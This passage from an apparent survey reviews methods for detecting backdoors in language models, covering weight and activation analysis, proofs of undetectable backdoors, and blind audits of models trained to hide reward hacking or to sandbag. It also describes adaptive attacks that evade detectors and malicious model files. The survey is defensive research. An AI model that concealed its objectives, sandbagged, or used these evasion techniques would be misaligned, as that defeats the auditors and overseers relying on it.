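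These trojans were also easy to memorize because half of the examples used to plant each one contained the same trigger, far more than an attacker needs.

The approach may also fail when the trigger is a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trojan responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter or a similar franchise. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the trojan. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have activated the hidden behavior. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the scanner's later steps, so it tests the scanner's starting assumption more than the scanner itself. But those steps search for a recurring string, which this kind of trigger need not have.

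Leaked training data is nevertheless one of the closest counterparts to the slow logins that exposed the XZ backdoor, because it is a by-product of how the attacker installed the trojan and appears without the trigger. An ordinary user would not see it, because users do not send the model an empty user turn and read the message it writes in their place.

### Reading the model's internal values

The memorization scanner uses some of the model's internal values, since it measures attention. The linear probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024 rely on them entirely. A linear probe multiplies each internal value by a fixed number and adds the results to get a score for the current prompt. The researchers chose these numbers by comparing the model's internal values on pairs of contrasting texts. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)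 reports that such probes predicted when the Sleeper Agents models were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99, even when the contrasting texts contained nothing about the trigger.

This AUROC measures how well the probe separates prompts, whereas the figures for most scanners measure how well they separate models. Like other monitors, a probe can protect a model in use, but an auditor without the trigger cannot use it to clear a model before release. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, add that the auditor needs some idea of the hidden behavior to choose the texts. The result also may not carry over to other model families or to a trojan that an attacker trained to evade the probe.

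*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined which parts of a model respond to a trigger, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed phrase switches the output from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal values into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching those features off did not necessarily stop the behavior. Finding these features also required prompts that contained the trigger.

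In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied similar trojans that the models' developers had planted during pre-training, the first phase of training on general text. The triggers were three Latin words. The researchers identified the ten attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for each trigger, and the ten that mattered most when the model continued ordinary text in the same language. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists for German shared six of their 14 distinct heads, a Jaccard index of 0.43. Chance would give an index below 0.01.

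If a trigger works through the same heads as ordinary German text, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity may miss it. Lasnier and colleagues did not test a detector, and a model that already writes German may be a special case. But their result differs from the separate processing that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in models fine-tuned on poisoned data. A detector built on the internal signs of one kind of trojan may therefore miss another.

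Internal values have so far been of limited use for recovering a trigger that is a situation, such as the year being 2028. In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knew the hidden behavior. They searched for a change to the internal values that would cause the behavior, then looked for known features resembling that change, hoping these would describe the trigger. The method worked on simple trojans but failed in more realistic settings.

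### Statistics of fine-tuning adapters

People often share a fine-tuned model as an adapter, a small file of changes to a public base model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), stores the change to a weight matrix as two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

ΔW = BA

A matrix with 3,584 rows and columns has about 12.8 million weights. The two thin matrices of a rank-16 adapter have about 115,000 in total. The adapter contains the whole weight difference, so the auditor does not have to compute it by subtraction.

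*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) trained a classifier on such differences, using one layer of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Khilar reports that classifiers of this kind reach an AUROC of 1.00, but that this one was trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. An auditor with a single suspect model would first have to produce such a collection of adapters.

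A simpler statistic requires only enough clean adapters to set a threshold. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 to recognize prompt injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorized instructions into a prompt. A trojan made the model label as harmless any prompt that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the trojan worked every time in the first test.

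For each adapter, Lelle measured the size of the change to each of 196 matrices, then calculated the standard deviation of those sizes. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this one number separated every trojaned adapter from every clean one. It did much worse on the 7-billion-parameter version.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Clean adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Trojaned adapters | 30 | 19 |
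| Range for clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24 to 10.52 | 5.78 to 6.32 |
| Range for trojaned adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.62 to 11.19 | 5.73 to 6.42 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Lelle attributes the drop to the random seed, the number that sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. In the larger model, adapters with the same seed had similar values regardless of how many poisoned examples they were trained on. Poisoning shifted the values by an average of about a quarter of the standard deviation among clean adapters, compared with about four standard deviations in the smaller model.

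The two groups are not quite comparable, because some of the trojans in the larger model barely worked. Those made with three poisoned examples had an average ASR of only 6%. Weak trojans do not explain the drop, though, because with 15 poisoned examples the ASR was 96% and the values still ranged from 5.80 to 6.36, almost exactly the range for clean adapters.

Model size may not be the cause either. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which is smaller than either Qwen model, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.56. Another simple statistic, the average size of the changes, perfectly separated the clean Llama adapters from the trojaned ones, but there were only three of each. The thresholds also depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every trojan at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. These results suggest that an auditor has to choose and calibrate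 a statistic for each base model and kind of adapter. They don't show whether a suitable statistic exists for large models.

Lelle also tested the adapters by running them. The test put about 40 fixed phrases in front of prompts that contained injections and checked whether one phrase was much better than the rest at making the model call those prompts harmless. A threshold set on the small Qwen model flagged all six trojaned adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and passed the single clean adapter. It also classified all four Llama adapters correctly, so the behavioral test transferred between models, unlike the weight statistic.

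However, the list included references to other RFC documents, and the trojan in the Qwen models responded to almost any of these. Without them, the test on the small model caught only 83% to 87% of the trojaned adapters, while the weight statistic caught all the rest. The defender also knew what the attacker would want from an injection filter, which makes the test much easier than it would be for a general chat model. For a trigger about an administrator's access token, the search for a single phrase that stood out failed completely when no phrase on the list resembled the trigger.

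### From a weight difference to a word

Adapter statistics can show an auditor that something is unusual, but not what to look for. *Watch the Weights*, a 2025 paper by Zhong and Raghunathan, uses the directions of the weight difference as well as its size. For each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates the directions in which the change most strongly affects the layer's output. It then monitors the model as it runs and flags prompts whose internal values align unusually well with one of these directions, compared with a set of harmless prompts.

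According to Khilar, this method caught 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the trojan, and flagged at most 1% of clean ones. It combines weight inspection with activation reading, since the weights determine what to look for in the activations, but the method can flag a prompt only by running the model.

Khilar tries to read the trigger from the weights without running the suspect model. The work is a single-author preprint that uses an artificial task. The models answer questions about capital cities, and the user often suggests a wrong answer. Normally, the model corrects the user, but if the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the trojan makes it agree with the user. The model splits this trigger into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon.

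To recognize the trigger, the model must react differently to at least one of these tokens, so fine-tuning should have changed the weights that process it. Khilar subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get ΔW. For each token k in the vocabulary, the method then calculates

σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

where x(k) is the list of internal values that represents the token when it reaches a given layer, measured by running the trusted base model. The double bars stand for the length of the resulting list, the square root of the sum of its squares. A large σ means that the change in the weights has a strong effect on that token.

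Since σ is high for some tokens in clean models too, Khilar makes the same calculation for pairs of clean fine-tuned models and converts each token's value to a standard score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's σ among the clean pairs. Suppose "the" has a σ of 3.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Suppose "ledger" has a σ of 0.9, with a clean mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Although "the" has the larger σ, its z is 0.5, while the z for "ledger" is 8.

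The method repeats this for several early layers, keeps each token's highest z, and discards punctuation and very short fragments. In the "Quartz ledger:" model, "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then test phrases containing that word.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and applied it to 14 trojaned models based on SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, each with about 360 million parameters. In all 14, the top token was part of the trigger. The models contained six different triggers, several of them planted more than once with different random seeds. In a separate test of whether a model contained a trojan, the method first flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences, it flagged none.

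The auditor needs a trusted reference and at least five clean fine-tuned models of the same base. The fine-tuned models don't have to perform the suspect model's task, so they are much easier to obtain than a labelled population. The triggers were also fairly prominent, since each appeared in one of every eight training prompts. Khilar did not test the final method on any model above 0.5 billion parameters, and adapter statistics declined on a larger model, which is a reason to doubt that the method would scale.

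Adaptive attackers defeated the method. One approach prevented it from identifying the trigger in any of the 16 models tested, and half of these trojans kept an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.00. An attacker who knew the exact calculation hid the trigger in all eight models tested, with no loss of ASR or clean accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each of these eight networks, but another token came first in the combined ranking. An auditor could examine a longer list of candidates, but it would include more false leads.

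When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the trojan still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The scan also ranked the trigger first in one model whose trojan no longer worked. The scanned weights therefore contain a trace of the trojan's training but are not essential to its operation, and an auditor has to run the model to find out whether a suspected trigger has any effect. A recovered token can still help protect a model. In a test of six trojans, deleting it from prompts lowered the average ASR from 1.00 to 0.05.

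### Comparing a suspect with its base model

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two related models. The auditor can compare their weights, internal values or outputs. Petrowitsch and colleagues tried all three on the same trojaned models, which they made from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. The hidden behaviors included giving a fixed reply, steering answers towards a topic, complying with harmful requests and expressing a negative view of one person.

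The researchers converted every comparison into a ranked list of words. If a trojan makes the model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top. Their weight comparison takes the main directions of the weight difference in each layer, as *Watch the Weights* does, and translates them into words. Applying the model's output layer directly to a direction from an early layer gives a poor translation, because the later layers would normally transform it first. The researchers therefore first multiplied each direction by a matrix that approximates the average effect of those later layers, a tool called the J++-lens.

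With this lens, the weight comparison ranked a word for the hidden behavior among its top ten words in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were six trained trojans, each in an ordinary and a stealthier version. For the stealthier version, the researchers trained the model to behave like its base model when the trigger was absent.

On the ordinary versions, comparing output probabilities on unrelated text worked as well as any other method, because the trojans made words connected with the hidden behavior slightly more likely even without the trigger. An auditor can see this behavioral symptom only by comparing the suspect model with its base model. In the stealthier versions, the symptom largely disappeared and comparisons of internal values also failed, but the weight comparison was mostly unaffected.

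Restricting training to certain layers had the opposite effect, hiding the trojans from the weight comparison but not from comparisons of outputs or internal values. So did shuffling the hidden units, which does not affect a network's outputs. None of the methods withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor would have reason to use at least two.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained clean controls on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A version of the weight comparison that looks for the trigger ranked it just as high in these controls. A high rank therefore shows that the model learned to recognize a word during fine-tuning, which can happen without a trojan. The same doubt applies to Khilar's ranking. As a partial safeguard, Khilar's training data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", with honest answers, and the method had to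 rank part of the real trigger above the words that occurred only in decoys.

The 11 successes do not count as detections, because the researchers had to know which word to look for to score each list. They describe the score as a way to compare methods. An auditor would not know the word and would have to read the lists and decide whether any of the words looked suspicious.

### What each method needed and found

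The table summarizes these results. The tests used different trojans, so the rows are not a ranking. The two methods that classify prompts are also not comparable with those that classify models. A dash means the sources used here give no figure.

| Method | Runs the suspect? | Needs besides the suspect | Parameters | Trojaned models tested | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, fixed reply | Yes | A second model as judge | 1.5 to 8 billion | About 30 | 43% to 92%, depending on the base model | – |
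| Memorization scanner, fixed reply | Yes | Nothing | 0.27 to 14 billion | 41 | 36 | 0 of 13 |
| Memorization scanner, insecure code | Yes | A program that finds security flaws | About 4 and 8 billion | 6 | 5 | – |
| Anthropic's probes | Yes | Contrasting texts | – | Judges prompts | AUROC above 0.99 | – |
| Adapter statistic, smaller Qwen | No | Clean adapters of the same kind | 1.5 billion | 30 | 30 | 0 of 4, used to set the threshold |
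| Adapter statistic, larger Qwen | No | Clean adapters of the same kind | 7 billion | 19 | 8 | 0 of 4, used to set the threshold |
| Fixed phrases, larger Qwen | Yes | A list with phrases close to the trigger | 7 billion | 6 | 6 | 0 of 1 |
| *Watch the Weights* | Yes | Base model and harmless prompts | – | Judges prompts | 56% to 100% of triggered prompts | At most 1% of clean prompts |
| Ranking the vocabulary by weight difference | No | Base model, a reference and at least five clean fine-tuned models | About 0.36 billion | 14 | 14, by one token of the trigger | 0 of 6 after rescaling |
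| Weight difference with the J++-lens | No | Base model, the lens and a known target word | 4 billion | 12 settings | 11, by a word in the top ten | Not a detector |

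## What proofs say about queries and weights

When a detector fails in an experiment, a better one might still succeed. A proof can show that every detector of a certain kind fails, including those nobody has invented yet, but only for networks and attackers that fit its assumptions.

Most proofs in this area concern efficient detectors, programs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. These proofs also assume that certain problems in cryptography have no efficient solution. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers have tried for years to refute them without success.

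### A trojan that responds only to a signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plans to secretly tell paying applicants which unimportant digits to change so that the classifier approves their loans. The bank will test the classifier, so the company needs a trigger that no test will find.

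A company that makes a classifier for loan applications can use digital signatures to build a backdoor into it. The holder of a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but forging a signature without the private key is infeasible. The company adds a component to the classifier that treats part of each application as a message and the rest as its signature. If the signature is valid, this component approves the loan. Otherwise the original classifier decides.

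Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse), an attacker can modify any classifier so that a valid digital signature in the input triggers a trojan. Even a tester who can query both the original and the trojaned classifier cannot efficiently find an input on which they differ, because that would require forging a signature.

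Access to the weights does not help anyone find a triggering input either, so the proof also applies to trigger reconstruction with gradients. But the weights do contain the signature check, which the researchers did not try to hide. Someone who recognized it would know the network was trojaned but could not activate the trojan. Engineers similarly learned about the XZ backdoor's signature check by reading the code. The theorem does not establish how easily a person or program could recognize such a check among billions of weights.

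A defender may be able to disable the trojan without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the network on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the outputs, since the noise is likely to spoil the signature. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can encode the signature so that it survives. Further training may not help either, because they also show how to rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged.

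### Trojaned weights that look random

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, in some networks, a trojan can also be hidden from someone who reads the weights. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are drawn at random and stay fixed while the output layer is trained. Each hidden unit computes u, the weighted sum of its inputs plus a random constant, and outputs cos(2πu). The output stays the same when u rises by 1 and changes sign when u rises by one half.

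The attacker draws the hidden weights from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret list of numbers called the key. Adding the key to any input changes every unit's sum by approximately a whole number plus one half. For example, a unit whose sum is 0.1 outputs 0.81, but if the key raises the sum by 3.5, to 3.6, the unit outputs −0.81. Every unit's output changes sign, so the network's total score does too, and a two-class classifier switches to the other class.

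Anyone with the key can easily check that the weights fit this pattern. Without the key, distinguishing the weights from ordinary random ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers use the same problems to design encryption that should resist quantum computers. If these problems are hard, no efficient program can distinguish the trojaned network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. The attacker can run the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm uses.

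For this class of networks, reading the weights therefore has no advantage over sending queries. But this trojan is easier to copy than the signature trojan, because anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker alters it can subtract the two to get the key. The proof also depends on leaving the hidden weights untrained, whereas developers train every layer of most modern networks. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a trojan could survive further training.

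### Deeper and pretrained networks

A random first layer can also hide a trojan in a network with many layers, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa show in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The first layer must stay fixed during training and compress its inputs into fewer numbers. The later layers can be trained, as long as they neither magnify nor shrink the differences between their inputs too much. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel intensities.

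The attacker's secret is a list of 1s and −1s that hardly changes the first layer's output when added to an input. Suppose the layer has one unit with the weights (0.9, −0.5, 1.1, 0.2). Adding (1, −1, −1, −1) to any input changes the unit's output by 0.9 + 0.5 − 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.1. With four weights, anyone could try all 16 lists. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient program can find a list that works nearly as well as the attacker's when the layer has many units and thousands of weights.

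The attacker chooses the list first and then draws random weights to fit it. These weights are distributed almost like clean ones, because clean random layers usually have such lists too. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one. For n inputs compressed into m numbers, the statistical distance between trojaned and clean networks is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. At a distance of 0.1, even a detector with unlimited computing power could classify a network correctly at most 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

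This trojan gives the attacker pairs of different inputs for which the network produces nearly identical outputs. It has no target label, but it could still be harmful in a system that compares images by their outputs.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the earlier cosine network. Someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so the trojan gives its owner no special power. The same search must also work on clean networks, because no efficient program can distinguish them from trojaned ones.

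*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attack adds a small pattern to the weights of the fully connected layers at the end of the network and hides it under random noise. Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), the problem of deciding whether a set of random points is slightly more spread out along one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. Anyone who knew the direction could measure the spread along it, but there are about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 coordinates out of 512. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm solves this problem.

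On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time for all three architectures. Across three datasets, accuracy on clean images fell by about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a buyer who knew the original accuracy could notice the larger drops. Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and a third trigger search, UNICORN, had an average advantage of 0.12 in distinguishing trojaned networks from clean ones, where guessing gives 0. The researchers did not test a detector that reads the weights without running the network, so the claim that such detectors would fail rests on the proof.

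That proof compares the trojaned classifier with a clean one that has had the same kind of noise added, not with the original. Honest publishers rarely have a reason to add noise to a finished classifier. A defender who has the original could subtract its weights and see that someone has altered the network, but would not know whether the change contains a trojan. Choudhary and colleagues would count rejecting the noisy clean version as a false alarm because it is harmless, but a cautious buyer might reject both the noisy and trojaned versions.

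### Defending against one input at a time

These proofs require the defender to judge a network without having seen a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider a monitor that has to judge whether a particular input is a trigger. They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function that labels each input 0 or 1.
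2. A trigger is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function from the same class of functions. It must give the trigger the wrong label, but may differ from the clean function on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function and a random input, or the trojaned function and the trigger, and has to say which. The defender can examine the function as well as run it.

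The random draw in step 2 makes defense possible. An attacker who could choose the trigger could make the two cases look alike.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "label a number 1 if it is above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give any single number either label, but no such rule labels 3 as 1 and 5 as 0. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

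max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

where Θ stands for a constant factor. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a trojan that affects one input in 10 million, VC · ε is 0.0001 and the defender almost always wins. If the trojan affects one input in 1,000, the product is 1 and the defender may do no better than guessing.

Rare trojans are easier to defend against because a small random sample of inputs probably contains none that the trojan affects, so the defender can learn the clean behavior from the suspect model itself. In the winning strategy, the defender runs the model on such a sample and uses its answers to predict the label of the disputed input. After repeating this with new samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises an alarm if the model's answer on the disputed input disagrees with it. This is behavioral testing, since it uses only the model's outputs.

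The general version of the defense takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defense works for all reasonably small logic circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two programs with the same behavior. Neural networks can imitate logic circuits, so under the same assumptions, no efficient defense works for every network.

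For decision trees, examining how the tree reaches its answer is faster than learning its behavior. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the label. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a billion reaches a given leaf 30 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input therefore has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching any leaf at least that deep. A trojan that affects very few inputs generally needs such a leaf, so the defender only has to follow the disputed input through the tree and raise an alarm if the path is unusually long.

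Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense. It resembles activation reading, but their example of a trojaned logical formula shows why it may be hard to extend to other functions. The formula gives the wrong answer on only one input, yet every gate receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Someone who looked for rare activity at individual gates would find nothing unless they first simplified the formula.

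### Why data poisoning cannot hide a secret rule

An attacker who only poisons the training data cannot insert a signature check directly, so the network has to learn from examples which inputs contain the trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that a defender can then learn the same rule.

Suppose an attacker plants a trojan with 10,000 labelled inputs, some with the trigger and some without. A defender who obtains 10,000 comparable examples can run the same training procedure and get a network that recognizes the trigger about as well as the attacker's does. If the secret rule that defines the trigger is too hard to learn, neither of them succeeds. The proof assumes that this rule affects training only through the labels.

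Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added the products and divided by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models with 10,000 triggered examples. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

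| Rule | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.90–0.94 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum | 0.82–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized many of the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones.

The main limitation is that the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko's theorem covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a network is trojaned. In another experiment, Kaneko obtained examples by running the trigger search PICCOLO on trojaned models and recording which inputs activated the trojan. This worked well when the trigger consisted of a few strings that all had to appear, but often failed when there were ten strings. The search also used the hidden reply, which an auditor usually would not know.

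### Which attackers the proofs describe

Reese and colleagues point out that organizations rely on public datasets and third-party pretrained models, and cannot fully vet either. An attacker who tampers with a dataset has very different powers from one who supplies the model.

An attacker who plants poisoned text or images in a public dataset does not control the weights, the training code or the random numbers, so the undetectability proofs do not apply. Kaneko's argument fits this attacker best, although it does not cover poisoned inputs optimized against a secret key. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that data poisoning would not meet their standard of undetectability, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of it. Most detector experiments used trojans planted by training, so the detectors' successes do not contradict the impossibility proofs. Khilar, who recovered trigger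 tokens from the weights of small language models, makes the same point.

A contractor, an insider or someone who uploads a finished model can construct the weights directly. This attacker could add a signature check to almost any network, and a defender who only sends queries could not find it. Hiding a trojan from someone who reads the weights is harder, and has been proved possible only for particular kinds of network. If the trojan depends on tampered random numbers, a customer can prevent it by supplying the numbers and verifying that the contractor used them. This defense does not help someone who downloads a finished model.

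The proofs do not settle whether detectors can find trojans trained to evade them, like those entrants built for the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge. A defender with enough triggered examples might learn the trigger rule, but a detector without such examples could still miss the trojan. The impossibility proofs do not guarantee that new detectors will miss it, either.

The proofs therefore do not settle whether a defender can find a trojan in an ordinary large language model, where training adjusts all the layers. No theorem shows that such a trojan must leave a trace that an efficient algorithm can find in the weights, or that an attacker can always avoid leaving one. Most of the hardness results also describe how difficulty grows with size, not how much computation it would take to inspect a particular model.

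Researchers have extended some of the constructions to language models, but with limits. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, a 2024 method by Kalavasis and others uses obfuscation to hide trojans even from someone who has the weights. It is far from practical, and its clean models must also contain obfuscated circuits. Kaneko describes another 2024 method, by Draguns and others, that builds cryptographic functions into a transformer's weights. Its developers claim that a defender cannot elicit the hidden behavior, but they do not claim that the altered weights are indistinguishable from clean ones.

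## Blind audits and the record of deployed models

In many experiments on planted trojans, the defender had help that an auditor would rarely have. In a blind audit, which is closer to practice, one group plants a behavior in a model and another group has to find out what it is.

Most blind audits have used models with a hidden tendency, such as flattering the user, rather than a trigger. A tester may come across a tendency in ordinary conversation, but is very unlikely to type an attacker's secret phrase by chance. These audits therefore provide only indirect evidence about trojans.

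### Audits for hidden tendencies

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means earning high ratings in ways the developers did not intend. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). A single model cannot show which methods work best in general, and people who know its objective cannot audit it blind again.

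Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent, so that anyone can repeat it. They trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviors, using either conversations that demonstrate the behavior or documents that describe it. They then trained the copies not to admit to the behavior, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

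The agent, based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with each suspect model and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with chat alone, and 16 times with each additional tool. The table shows the overall success rates they reported for some of these tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses internal values? | Success rate |
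|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Suspect continues many pieces of raw text | No | 58.0% |
| Suspect writes the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Suspect continues answers that the auditor has begun | No | 51.6% |
| Records of automated test conversations | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools only query the model. Tools that use its internal values raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. These tools made little difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

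These results favor behavioral testing over activation reading, but they don't test weight inspection, because none of the tools examined the weights without running the model. The three best tools used a second language model to write a wide variety of prompts. Without it, the same techniques scored about 35%, no better than ordinary chat.

The agent also failed to use some of the evidence from inside the models. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced the expected answers only for the test cases. A tool that reads internal values showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A more skilled auditor might have used the same tool better.

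One of the 14 behaviors resembles a trojan. The model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, and none of the tools that use the model's internal values helped. When the agent used a tool that made the model write the user's messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it identified the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

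Bullwinkel and colleagues' memorization scanner for trojaned models relies on the same kind of leak. Both results come from models with a prominent trigger, because in AuditBench, too, half of the conversations used to plant a behavior demonstrated it.

### Models with a password

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a blind audit closer to the problem of trojans. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. The sandbagging models did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password, so the password switched the hidden behavior off, rather than on as a trojan's trigger does. The auditors received two such models and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that were meant to mislead the auditors.

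After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one of the five models correctly and had wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. Linear probes, which read internal values, gave better evidence than conversations did, but the odd habits also triggered them. Once they could train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

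The audit involved only one team and five models, so it cannot provide reliable error rates. But it shows that an opponent can defeat an audit by making clean models look suspicious, as well as by making a trojaned model look clean.

### A wrong answer that passed its controls

Jane Street's 2026 contest, which used real triggers, shows how easily an investigator can mistake an odd output for a trojan. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, March 2026) claimed solutions for all three large models. For model 1, the supposed trigger was a system message giving the date as October 2025. With this message, the model agreed to write "I hate you" 100 times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months and years did not have this effect.

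The results Jane Street announced in May showed that Kruger's answers for all three models were wrong. Kruger now attributes the behavior to the original model's tendency to play along with a role. The real trigger for model 1 was a board from the Game of Life, drawn with full stops and the letter O. Kruger's analysis of the weight difference had ranked both characters highly, but Kruger dismissed them as noise and followed up "October" instead.

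A behavioral test therefore appeared to confirm the wrong clue, even though the weights contained the right one. According to Kruger, Jane Street listed this kind of weight analysis among the three approaches that had worked. Still, only three of about 100 entrants fully solved model 1.

### Malicious code in model files

The lesson from software is based on implants found in real systems, such as the XZ Utils backdoor. Attackers have also uploaded malicious models to public sites, but the known cases involve ordinary code in the model's files, not behavior trained into its weights.

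Some model files use pickle, a Python format for saving and restoring objects. Loading such a file can run code hidden inside it, according to the security company Rapid7. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes two files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that were named as if they contained weights. When loaded, they ran commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the files as unsafe, but people could still download them.

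File scanners can catch such code because it consists of instructions in a known format, but they sometimes miss it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports that every scanner on Hugging Face missed a file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. The file's size showed that it was fake, since at 10.2 kilobytes it was about 30,000 times too small to be the language model it was presented as.

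*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a larger search, on 26 November 2026, of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models from two attackers. The models were downloaded 2,428 times in total, though fewer people may have been affected. All five used GGUF, a common file format for running language models on a personal computer.

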